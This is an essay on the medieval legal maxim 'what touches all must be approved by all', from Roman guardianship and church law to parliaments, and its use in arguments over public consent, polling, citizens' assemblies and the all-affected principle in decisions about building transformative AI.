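# "What touches all must be approved by all" and decisions about transformative AI

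## What did the maxim require in Roman and church law, and how did it reach parliaments?

The Latin legal maxim "Quod omnes tangit ab omnibus approbari debet" means "what touches all must be approved by all". It began as a phrase in a Roman law about guardians. Church lawyers turned it into a general rule in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and kings then cited it when they called assemblies. Some writers now apply it to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. These writers argue that a few companies or states are not entitled to decide alone whether and how to build such systems.

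That is a claim about legitimacy, the right to decide for others. Legitimacy is separate from whether the decision is good and whether people accept it. A company might make a wise choice that the public accepts, and might still have had no right to make it.

### A rule about guardians

The phrase comes from a law of the sixth-century emperor Justinian (Code 5.59.5.2). Under Roman law a fatherless child had a guardian, sometimes several, to manage the child's property. Justinian ruled that guardians who managed a ward's property together could end the shared administration only if all of them agreed, "ut, quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur" ("so that what touches all alike may be approved by all"). The rule applied whether a guardian was appointed by will, after an official inquiry or under the general law. *La máxima "quod omnes tangit" una aproximación al estado del tema*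 (Merello Arecco, 2005) reprints the Latin passage in which Justinian gives his reason, that it would be absurd for a guardianship to end when one of the guardians had not consented and perhaps did not even know.

Historians disagree about what the demand meant. Condorelli (2013), in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, argues that all the guardians had to consent. According to an essay in Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta*, an online discussion of the English charter of 1215, they only had to be summoned before a court. The Latin favours Condorelli, since Justinian wrote that all must "lend their authority" to the act, which requires more than attendance. All later legal uses of the phrase still raise the question of whether people had a right to refuse or only a right to be summoned.

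### Cathedral chapters and church councils

The words were easy to apply outside their original context, and church lawyers began doing so in the 1180s. One of Condorelli's earliest examples is an anonymous French commentary on who may judge a heretical pope. Its author suggested, with a "perhaps", that heresy touches every judge in the Church and that all of them should therefore condemn it.

A few years later, Bernard of Pavia, an Italian canonist (an expert in church law), brought the phrase into wide circulation. He was writing about the cathedral chapter, the body of clergy who shared with the bishop in running a diocese. In the chapter's business, he wrote, one must seek the consent of all, "so that what touches all may be approved by all". But he added that if a minority resists, the majority prevails, unless the minority can show a reasonable cause for its dissent. The maxim therefore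 entered mainstream church law together with majority decision, which the guardians' rule had excluded.

Popes also used the maxim. Innocent III, pope from 1198 to 1216, ruled that the bishop and the archdeacon must jointly choose and remove rural deans, the priests who supervised groups of country parishes (X 1.23.7). His reason was that the dean served both of them, and imperial law required that all approve what touches all. Since only two people had to agree, each in effect had a veto.

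His successor Honorius III faced a larger quarrel. The archbishop of Sens and the bishops under him had refused to admit the delegates of the cathedral chapters to a provincial council, although it was going to discuss the chapters' own affairs. The chapters appealed to Rome, and Honorius replied with "Etsi membra", a decretal (a papal letter that settles a point of law). He ordered the bishops to invite the chapters and admit their delegates to the discussion, above all on matters that touched them. He argued from St Paul's image of the Church as one body, in which the head cannot tell the feet that it has no need of them. Bernard of Parma added the maxim in the standard commentary on the collection containing this letter, where he noted that the pope had ruled rightly because what touches all must be approved by all. Honorius had given the chapters a part in the discussion, but he had not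 made the council's decisions depend on their consent.

Bernard of Parma wrote in the same comment that lay people, the great majority of Christians, had no place in a church council unless they were specially invited or the council was dealing with the faith or marriage. In his view, those subjects touched them and the rest of the Church's business did not. The maxim could exclude people as well as include them, because someone first had to decide whom a matter touched, and in this case the clergy decided.

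In 1298 Boniface VIII published the *Liber Sextus*, a new official book of church law, with 88 general rules at the end. Rule 29 reads "Quod omnes tangit debet ab omnibus approbari". Scholars attribute the drafting of these rules to Dino del Mugello, a professor of Roman law at Bologna. Merello Arecco points out that the drafter changed Justinian's wording in three places, adding "debet" (must), replacing "comprobetur" with "approbari", and dropping "similiter" (alike). Joint guardians all held the same office over the same property, so a decision touched them alike. Without "similiter", the rule could reach people whom a decision touches very unequally. Other writers of the period used a softer verb, "tractari", so that what touches all must be *discussed* by all.

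### Each person, or the body?

Lawyers held that whether one person could block a decision requiring everyone's approval depended on how people held the matter in common. Bernard of Parma had already made this distinction, and according to Condorelli, Dino del Mugello's commentary on the 1298 rule settled it.

Several people may share something as individuals (*ut singuli*), each with a separate right in it, and then each of them must approve. Dino's example was land whose several owners want to burden it with a servitude, such as a neighbour's right of way. The grant is void unless every owner agrees. The same rule applied to joint guardians.

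Giovanni d'Andrea, a canonist of the next generation, carried the idea into public law with a case about whether the pope could order acolytes, minor clergy who were free to marry, to live in continence. Bartholomew of Brescia had thought he could, because the pope had fullness of power. Giovanni answered that the pope could bind only future acolytes. Those already ordained had acquired a freedom to marry, and nobody could take it from them without their consent. Condorelli sees in this an early form of the idea that individuals have rights against the legislator. The case supports that reading, since even the pope needed the consent of each person who held the right.

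Roman texts the lawyers cited also show what they meant by "touch". One concerned the right to channel water from a spring. Whoever granted this right had to ask the people who already had a right to use the water, because the grant would reduce their right. Being touched here meant standing to lose part of a right. The modern all-affected principle is much broader, holding that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

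Other matters belonged to people as a body (*ut collegium* or *ut universi*), such as the election of a chapter's head or the sale of its property. For these matters, every member had a right to be summoned and a duty to attend. Experts in Roman law required two-thirds of the members to be present, and a majority of those present then decided for all. In a college of thirty, twenty had to come and eleven of them could decide, so little more than a third of the members could bind the rest. The law treated the majority's act as everyone's. As Giovanni d'Andrea put it, "All are said to do what the greater part does".

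In church bodies, the greater part (*maior pars*) also had to be the sounder part (*sanior pars*) to prevail, so a minority with better reasons could win. This rule depended on appeal to a superior, who judged whose reasons were better. Cardinals electing a pope had no superior, so Alexander III and the Third Lateran Council of 1179 dropped the test of reasons for papal elections and required a two-thirds majority.

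The line was less clear in practice. Bernard of Parma held that a majority was enough only for business that a chapter could not avoid, such as elections. For optional measures, such as a new statute on how to divide the canons' incomes, he wanted everyone's agreement, even though the members were acting as a body. That seems sensible, since such a statute directly affects each canon's livelihood. But it also left room to argue about which kind of approval a measure needed, and winning that argument largely settled the outcome, because one objector in thirty could stop a right of way but had only one vote, and perhaps an appeal, in an election.

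### The royal summons

By the thirteenth century rulers across Europe were calling assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns, and their clerks, who knew both Roman and church law, could use the maxim to justify them. The emperor Frederick II cited it in 1244 when he summoned the princes of the empire to Verona. In the best-known case, Edward I of England summoned the clergy to parliament in 1295, when he was in difficulties with France, Wales and Scotland. He opened his letter with the "most just law" that what touches all should be approved by all, and inferred from it that common dangers call for remedies devised in common.

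Historians have argued over how seriously to take those words. Condorelli thinks they were more than a learned flourish, because Edward said something similar a few years later, in a dispute with Boniface VIII over Scotland. He wrote that, by the custom of England, business touching the state of the kingdom required the counsel of all whom it touched. That does show a settled habit of thought, but the word in the later letter is *consilium*, counsel, which a king can take without following.

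People usually invoked the maxim over taxes. In 1357 Cardinal Albornoz, who governed the Papal States for an absent pope, invoked it when he abolished the taxes that local strongmen had imposed over the previous twenty-five years. He kept taxes that a town's general council had agreed to by majority, which is approval as a body.

"All" in these assemblies meant rather few people. The French jurist Jean Faure wrote that when a lord's claim touches a great many people, one must summon their officers if they form a corporation, and otherwise the prelates or barons who have authority over them. He admitted that in lawsuits the French royal court instead called the inhabitants and let them appoint an agent. But when the court wanted taxes, it followed his rule and called only "prelates, barons, and notable towns". After 1378, when two rival popes divided Europe, the church reformers Conrad of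 Gelnhausen and Henry of Langenstein called for a general council to end the schism. Since nobody could assemble all Christians, they adjusted the maxim: what touches all must be dealt with by all, *or on behalf of all*.

Lawyers took the legal device for acting on behalf of others from the Roman law of agency. Under the Code, a man who sent an agent to court with full power (*plena potestas*) had to accept the result. He could sue the agent for fraud, but he could not reopen the case. By the end of the thirteenth century, English kings were regularly ordering counties and towns to send representatives with full power to consent to whatever the king should ordain in his court and council. This benefited the king because a town could not claim afterwards that its representative had exceeded his instructions or had to go home and ask.

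### A veto or a hearing?

Post (1943), in *Plena Potestas and Consent in Medieval Assemblies*, found historians divided over how much force this consent had. J. G. Edwards had argued in 1934 that full power implied an almost sovereign consent, which limited the king and became a root of Parliament's later supremacy. Others thought the formula expressed involuntary consent to what the government had already decided. Post thought both sides relied too much on modern ideas of representation, so he examined what thirteenth-century lawyers understood by the words.

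Post argued in *Studies in Medieval Legal Thought* (1964) that representation followed the model of a court of law. Delegates defended the rights of the people who had sent them, then consented to the prince's superior right, as supreme judge, to make the final decision. He called representation "not a democratic but a royal institution". Taxation worked the same way. A king could ask for an extraordinary tax when the defence of the realm required it. Everyone's consent was needed because the danger touched everyone, but defence against it was also a public interest, which stood above private rights. On this view, the delegates could contest the king's case but could not overrule him once he had proved it.

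The wording of the summonses supports Post. Delegates who brought full power to consent to what the king *shall ordain* had agreed in advance to be bound, and the phrase gave them no power to substitute a decision of their own. "Etsi membra" also supports him, because it ordered that the chapters be admitted to the discussion. So does the king's greater power, since he decided when to call an assembly and what to put before it.

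Post's account works less well when the king was asking for money. Even Edwards's explanation of full power, that the king wanted *sure* consent to taxation, implies that he could not count on getting it. For Castile, Merello Arecco cites the legal historian Alfonso García Gallo, who found that the Cortes, the kingdom's assembly, could only petition, not impose its will. Yet where its consent was required, a refusal stopped the king from acting as he pleased. This was a fragile kind of veto, since the Cortes met only when the king called it and the law was unclear about what followed if he went ahead without it.

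Post seems right about the legal theory. The maxim entitled those it covered to be summoned and heard, but when they acted as a body, it did not by itself give them the final decision. Whether an assembly could resist a king depended on the country's custom and on how badly he needed the money. People had a firm veto when they approved as individuals, each with a right of their own to lose, but no king proposed to levy a tax on that basis.

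### Las Casas and the consent of the Indians

One writer came close to applying that stricter standard to a whole political order. By the fourteenth century some jurists, including Lupold of Bebenburg in about 1340, held that the maxim expressed natural reason and belonged to the law common to all peoples. If they were right, it also applied to Christians' dealings with people who knew nothing of Roman law.

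Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who spent fifty years defending the peoples of the Americas against their Spanish conquerors, applied the maxim to Spanish rule there in *De thesauris*, a treatise from the 1560s. Spain based its right to rule on a 1493 grant from Pope Alexander VI. *Bartolome de Las Casas and the Tradition of Medieval Law* (Pennington, 1970) traces his reply to the church-law rule that no one could impose a bishop on an unwilling people, a rule justified by the maxim. He argued that a pope had even less right to impose a king on a free foreign people who had rulers of their own. In his view, the papal grant gave Spain at most a claim *to* the Indies (*ius ad rem*), like that of a bishop whose election awaits confirmation. Spain would gain a right *in* them (*ius in re*), with power to govern, only when the inhabitants consented. Las Casas added that the consent must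 be free, and that the Spaniards should seek it with gentle words and good reasons.

Tierney (2004), in *The Idea of Natural Rights*, describes the most demanding view of whose consent the maxim required. On his reading, Las Casas applied it to each individual Indian and held that, where natural liberty was at stake, a majority could not prejudice the rights of those who withheld consent, and the dissenters should prevail. Tierney calls this a "quirk" in the argument and an extreme doctrine of individual rights.

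The passages from *De thesauris* that Pennington and Condorelli quote speak of the consent of "peoples" and their kings, which sounds like approval as a body. One passage adds "those whose right is diminished", and in *De regia potestate* Las Casas asked for the consent of "all free men" before a ruler laid burdens on them. Neither phrase states that a single refusal would be enough to block Spanish rule. Older law does support Tierney's reading that each individual had to consent. Lawyers had long required everyone's agreement where each person held a separate right, and Las Casas regarded liberty as a right that belongs to every human being and is beyond price. If liberty is like a share in a co-owned field, no majority can sign it away. Tierney's reading is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the theory, but the claim that Spanish rule needed the free consent of the peoples concerned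 is better supported.

### From guardians to constitutions

The essay published by Liberty Fund defends the step from Justinian's guardians to parliaments, though it grants that the step can look like an artificial stretch. Medieval lawyers saw in the text a principle of due process and extended its rationale to a situation that had never arisen in ancient Rome. The English jurist Sir Edward Coke later treated Magna Carta the same way. He drew from the 1215 charter the rule that the monarch could not tax without the consent of Parliament, which did not exist in 1215. The maxim was also used in Anglo-American thought, and a 2013 chapter by the historian Bruce Brasington follows that use as far as the ratification of the United States Constitution.

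## Who applies the maxim to transformative AI, and what form of approval do they propose?

Few writers on AI quote the maxim. The clearest example is Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the news site Vox, who closed a 2024 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with it. AGI would be a machine able to reason about any subject and to outstrip people at it, and several companies are trying to build one. Samuel called the maxim an old Roman proverb and gave it as "What touches all should be decided by all". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

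1. What touches all should be decided by all.
2. AGI would touch everyone, because it could wipe out humanity or make people subservient to it.
3. A few companies are building AGI although the public never agreed to it, and polls suggest that most Americans do not want it.
4. The companies are therefore wrong to go ahead unless the public has a say in whether such AI should exist.

Samuel's argument depends more on the danger of AGI than on the maxim. Electricity and the printing press also touched nearly everyone, and she does not argue that their inventors should have held a vote. She thinks AGI differs because the scale of the threat puts it in a class with nuclear and biological weapons. Her working rule, that everyone should decide about the few technologies that endanger everyone, is therefore narrower than the maxim.

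### Three objections

Samuel disputes some people's claim that the public has already consented by using AI products such as ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Samuel argues that consent must be informed, and few users know, for example, how much energy these systems consume. Many also use them under pressure, because they fear falling behind at work. And a person who consents to a chatbot has not thereby consented to AGI. The last argument is the strongest, since customers do not normally endorse whatever the seller builds next. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) adds the case of people who never used the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who, unlike the car's buyer, never signed any forms. Even if a product has a billion users, most people are in the same position as the pedestrian.

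Another objection is that the public knows too little to direct inventors. Samuel agrees that voters should not settle the technical details of AI policy, but she thinks they can judge whether a government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards, and whether some kinds of AI should not exist. A public assembly on AI described by Tech Policy Press provides some evidence for this. Participants saw the benefits of AI in medical diagnosis and of face recognition in public safety, and they also raised concerns about inaccurate diagnoses, discrimination and loss of privacy. But those were existing systems with familiar uses, and superintelligence is a harder subject on which even experts disagree.

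The third objection is that nobody can stop innovation. Samuel calls this a myth, pointing out that scientists have not cloned human beings, that biologists organised a moratorium on certain DNA experiments around the Asilomar conference of 1975, and that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred states from storing nuclear weapons in space. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of inevitability benefits the people building these systems, because the public then stops asking whether anyone should build them. Samuel's examples show that people can hold a technology back, but they are weaker evidence for approval by all, since scientists organised the moratorium and governments negotiated the treaty.

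### "Decided" instead of "approved"

Samuel also changed the maxim's verb from "approved" to "decided", which implies more power for the public. Deciding means choosing among options, usually with some influence over what they are, whereas approving means accepting or refusing what somebody else proposes. Without approval nothing changes, so joint guardians who disagreed remained guardians.

A rule that all must decide also protects each person less. A large group will in practice decide by vote, and the losers must live with the result, whereas requiring each individual's approval would let any one person refuse. Under a rule of approval, companies must wait until they get it, but a rule that all must decide leaves it unclear what companies already building AI may do before the decision.

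Samuel asks for less than her verb suggests. She thinks it wrong to ignore the public's general wishes, which would give the public a role closer to advising a medieval king than to making the decision.

### The same demand in other words

Most writers who want the public to have a say argue for it without quoting the Latin maxim. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Austin objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to weigh the harms of AI against its benefits. A 2026 column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

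These demands vary considerably in strength. *The Right to AI* (2025) rests on a form of the all-affected principle but calls only for input, which a company can collect and ignore. Green calls for the consent of society, but concedes that nobody could give every American a consent form, so elected officials would have to act for them. Medieval lawyers took the same step when they let representatives approve for a town. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a law is legitimate only if all citizens *could* rationally accept it. This standard keeps the maxim's "all" but replaces actual approval with a thought experiment that someone still has to conduct.

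The Statement on Superintelligence comes closest to a rule of approval. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, published it in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. By 2026 more than 133,000 people had signed.

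This ban would stay in place until scientists judged superintelligence safe and the public supported lifting it. Samuel suggests a reason the public's view should matter even once a system is known to be safe. In another essay for Vox, she asks whether even a perfectly benevolent "AI god" would be a bad idea because it would leave too little room for human choice, a question on which scientists have no special authority.

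The Statement does not define whose buy-in counts, how much of it is "strong" or who would certify it. "Buy-in" is also a weak word for a right, since a manager seeks it for a plan that already exists and a company might win it by advertising. The institute published a poll at the same time. According to a comment on a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a commentary, treats the 64% as agreement with the Statement. But the reported wording is about safety, so the result is poor evidence that people also want a public veto.

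### Whether to build, or how?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he had constantly argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied that any such process would have to begin with whether to build the technology. He argued that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. He asked Amodei whether any country's public would choose to build a replacement for its own labour, and whether a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit would permit self-improving AI.

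Amodei's own suggestions would give the public a role later on. He has said that representative governments might have input into Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, but that he would not do this today because legislatures are slow. He has written that society must have a say in how AI is *used*. He has also said he is open to joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expects to be "the work of years". But he also thinks that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2027, and if he is right about both timelines, the public will get its say after the main decision has been made.

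Talk of "democratising AI" makes this gap harder to see. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that people use the phrase to mean four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and shared control over its governance. Everyone could therefore have a cheap chatbot while the public had no control over AI. Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence, since a public in control might choose to restrict access.

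Lovely is right that the companies have skipped the question of whether to build. He is less convincing when he says the public would vote no, because the polls are not so clear.

### Ways of asking the public

The main proposals and experiments differ in who takes part, what participants may decide and whether anyone has to act on the result. Some use a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to reflect a population that hears evidence and deliberates before recommending or deciding something.

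| Form | Who takes part | What they may decide | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls, 2026 | 1,000 to 2,000 Americans in each | Nothing; they answer a set question | No |
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a version of Claude | No; the company chose how to use them |
| Global consultation, proposed August 2026 | Chatbot users, later also members of assemblies | What AI is for and what it must never do | Not in law, but defectors would pay a price |
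| Global citizens' assembly, proposed September 2026 | People who reflect humanity's diversity | The pace of the most advanced AI | Through trust between rivals, without force |

#### Opinion polls

Polls are the cheapest way to ask the public, and the only one that has produced much evidence about what people think of the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national surveys from 2026.

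| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
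| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
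| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, and the share who wanted companies to stop or slow down was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety, which probably explains much of the difference, since people more readily support a pause when they are given a reason for it. If a few words can move the result by 22 points, a poll is a poor way to authorise a decision. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that polls give only broad indicators of what people think of different proposals for regulation.

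Still, a majority in every poll thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. These results seriously weaken any claim that the public has consented to the present pace. But they don't fully support Lovely's claim, because far more people want to slow AI down than stop it.

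#### Anthropic's exercise and what followed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles for Claude from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than the one trained on the company's own principles.

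*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) raises two problems: a majority of participants chose the principles even where substantial minorities disagreed, and the AI then had to interpret vague phrases such as "good for humanity". The exercise resembled approval as a body, but without the rights of attendance and appeal that church law attached to such approval.

Anthropic later used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, over a single week in 2025, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore concludes that Anthropic has shown that public input works, but that the company lacks the will to use it.

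Other companies have a similar record. According to The New Atlantis, Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to prototype ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks the company could have supported far more. Meta's Community Forums were larger. The first, in 2022, had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality, and two later ones covered topics such as how open chatbots should be with users. None of the three covered whether to build more powerful AI, which supports Lovely's complaint.

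In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) regard the Anthropic and Meta exercises as promising first steps and propose a framework of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has handed its decisions to a democratic process. Such a scale is useful because a larger exercise does not necessarily give participants more say. Anthropic's 2025 interviews reached about eighty times as many people as its 2023 exercise but gave them less to decide.

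#### An assembly for the world

Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, have called for a global citizens' assembly on AI, an idea they were already developing in Fortune (2023). Seger and colleagues explain that choosing members by lot is appealing because volunteers for a consultation select themselves, so their conclusions have only a weak claim to represent everyone else.

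By August 2026 Landemore thought there might be too little time to begin with an assembly, and she proposed a three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Participants would then deliberate with one another online and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

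She admits that the early stages would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and the models that summarise their answers are biased. She argues that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without starting again. That is a reasonable defence of an imperfect beginning, but the companies whose power is at issue would still host the first round and own the models that summarise it.

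A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that the industry should pace itself. They argue that companies cannot slow down alone because their rivals might not, and that the United States and China face the same problem with each other.

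Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each does best to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and to leave if he does not. The hunters therefore need assurance more than force. For AI, that means checks on what each company is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but they cannot reassure a rival government, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang look to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity to be that witness.

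This depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If a government thinks that building transformative AI first would be worth more than a shared slowdown, it will race even when it trusts its rivals to hold back, and no witness will change its mind. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it, assurance that rivals will hold back will not be enough on its own to persuade the US government to slow down.

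### Do these exercises only look like public power?

Lovely describes the companies' consultations as little more than dressed-up "market research", since the companies decide whether and how to use the answers. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam raise a similar worry in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They discuss online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore, and warn that such platforms can engage people without giving them influence unless institutions commit themselves to the process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) requires that participants credibly represent the public and that any review of decisions have "teeth".

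Landemore has the best reply. She points out that public input improved Anthropic's model. She also compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. States that rejected the constitution could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable terms for buying chips. She concedes that many countries violate the Declaration, but argues that people can organise around a norm, and at present they have none. She also doesn't want consultation to depend on companies' goodwill, so she asks Meta to create a standing institution and governments to provide funding, official status and a commitment to act on the results.

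That answers the charge that consultation is useless, but it does less to answer the charge that participants have no power, because a company can learn from the public's advice while keeping the right to refuse it. Timing is also a problem. The Declaration gained its weight over decades, and Landemore wants to begin with chatbots precisely because there may be only a few years. An essay on AI and democratic publics for the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises researchers' attention to assemblies, which meet for a limited period, and argues for studying lasting publics instead. After an assembly ends, someone else has to press a company or a government to act on what it said.

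Some Americans have already voted more directly, though on a smaller question. Grech (2026), in *AI Needs Your Help. So Does Humanity*, a personal newsletter, reports that dozens of places voted in November 2026 on local measures to ban data centres or end their tax breaks, and that all but one passed. Companies need land, water and electricity from these places, much as medieval kings needed money from their towns, so these places have some leverage when they refuse. But a local ban only keeps data centres out of that area, and the company can train the same model elsewhere.

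## Who counts as "all" when a decision could touch everyone?

Most people have even less say over AI than residents of the American towns that voted on data centres, because they cannot vote in the country where it is trained. Whether this wrongs them depends on whether "all" includes them.

Political theorists usually discuss this question under the all-affected principle, the maxim's modern form. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle to the Latin phrase and thinks it appeals because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that many credit the current version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in it. Dahl thought this was probably the best general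 principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics profoundly affected his country.

Dahl's version covers only governments. Many later writers extend it to companies, charities and even individuals, and it applies directly to an AI company only with that extension.

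### The boundary problem

Before a democracy can vote on anything, someone must decide who gets to vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. Suppose a country holds a vote on whether foreigners should have a say about AI. Letting only citizens take part assumes that foreigners should have no say, while including foreigners assumes that they should. An earlier vote on who may take part would need its own electorate, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that no group can decide its own membership democratically.

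In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius replies that Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as a method of deciding and democracy as an ideal. We cannot use a vote to decide who takes part in it, but we might still be able to work out who should from the democratic ideal.

In his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin looked for an ideal of who should belong to the electorate. If democratic theory had no view on this, he argued, any electorate would be as good as any other, and even the Soviet Union could pass for a democracy. Countries normally define the electorate by nationality, which rests on shared territory or history. Goodin thought this made sense only because people who live near each other tend to affect each other's interests. If so, the electorate should include everyone whose interests a decision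 affects.

But whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. Suppose a company in one country is deciding whether to train a much more capable AI model. Going ahead may affect billions of people, while declining may affect mainly the company's own staff and investors. Nobody can know who was entitled to vote until the vote is over, yet the result depends on who voted. Goodin concluded that a rule based on who is *actually* affected is incoherent.

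He therefore considered everyone whom the decision *might* affect, meaning anyone whose position would change from the present situation under any possible outcome. In the AI company's case, that already includes nearly everyone.

Then Goodin asked who chooses the options. The company might have considered a narrower medical model, or closing down, and those options would affect different people. The agenda for almost any decision could have included an option that would affect any given person. Taken this far, the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

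That looks absurd for a decision about a town's swimming pool, and Goodin accepted that it was impossible in practice. He suggested instead international law that would let people claim compensation for the effects of other people's decisions. Compensation may work for a polluted river, but it cannot work for human extinction, and a company could not pay for a much smaller catastrophe either.

Someone who rejects Goodin's last step, the argument about agendas, can still conclude that this decision about transformative AI affects the whole world. One of the two options the company is already considering would change everyone's life if it succeeded.

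### The woman and her suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. He imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect each of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote on it. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini adds the example of candidates for a university job, who have a great deal at stake but clearly should not sit on the hiring committee.

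Joseph Carens, a political theorist who writes on immigration, agrees that the woman should decide, but he thinks the example leaves out a limit on her choice. When Nozick was writing in the early 1970s, American law did not let her marry another woman, so a democratic majority had already removed some of her options. In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration* (2024), Carens argues that asking who has a say is never enough, because some options should be ruled out whoever votes. Migrant workers may agree to give up basic rights to enter a rich country, but he denies that their agreement makes the bargain acceptable, since "Desperate people will agree to almost anything". One could say the same of a very poor population that voted for a dangerous AI project in the hope of getting rich.

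Defenders of the all-affected principle usually answer Nozick by saying that the principle is limited by rights people already have. The woman has a right to choose her husband, and the university has a right to choose its staff. Others are owed a say only where nobody has a prior right to decide alone. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) makes a related argument that even an ideal democracy with an unlimited electorate should have limits on what it may vote about.

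Valentini isn't satisfied with this reply. A university may let the whole department vote on a new colleague or appoint a small committee with outside experts, and both seem acceptable. The principle would favour the first but gives no reason to think anything is wrong with the second. In her view, affected people's interests usually deserve consideration, but whether they should also get a vote depends on the institution's purpose and on what is feasible. This is a good objection to using the principle as a complete theory of who decides, but it gives less support to the claim that a company may risk strangers' lives.

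### Does the company have a right to decide alone?

The company could claim to be in the woman's position, since it is using its own computers and money. Nozick gives this claim some support in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he held that people may be entitled to decide about resources simply because someone transferred that entitlement to them. But ownership does not normally include a right to endanger other people. For example, the owner of a car may not race it past a school.

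A rejected suitor loses something he hoped for but had no right to. A rival firm that loses customers to the new model is in much the same position. The same is usually said of an illustrator who loses commissions, although that case is harder because a whole profession may lose its living. Someone killed in an AI catastrophe, however, loses a life that nobody else was entitled to risk. The prior-rights reply therefore lets the company train a model that merely beats its competitors, but doesn't give it the right to decide alone whether to train one that seriously endangers the public.

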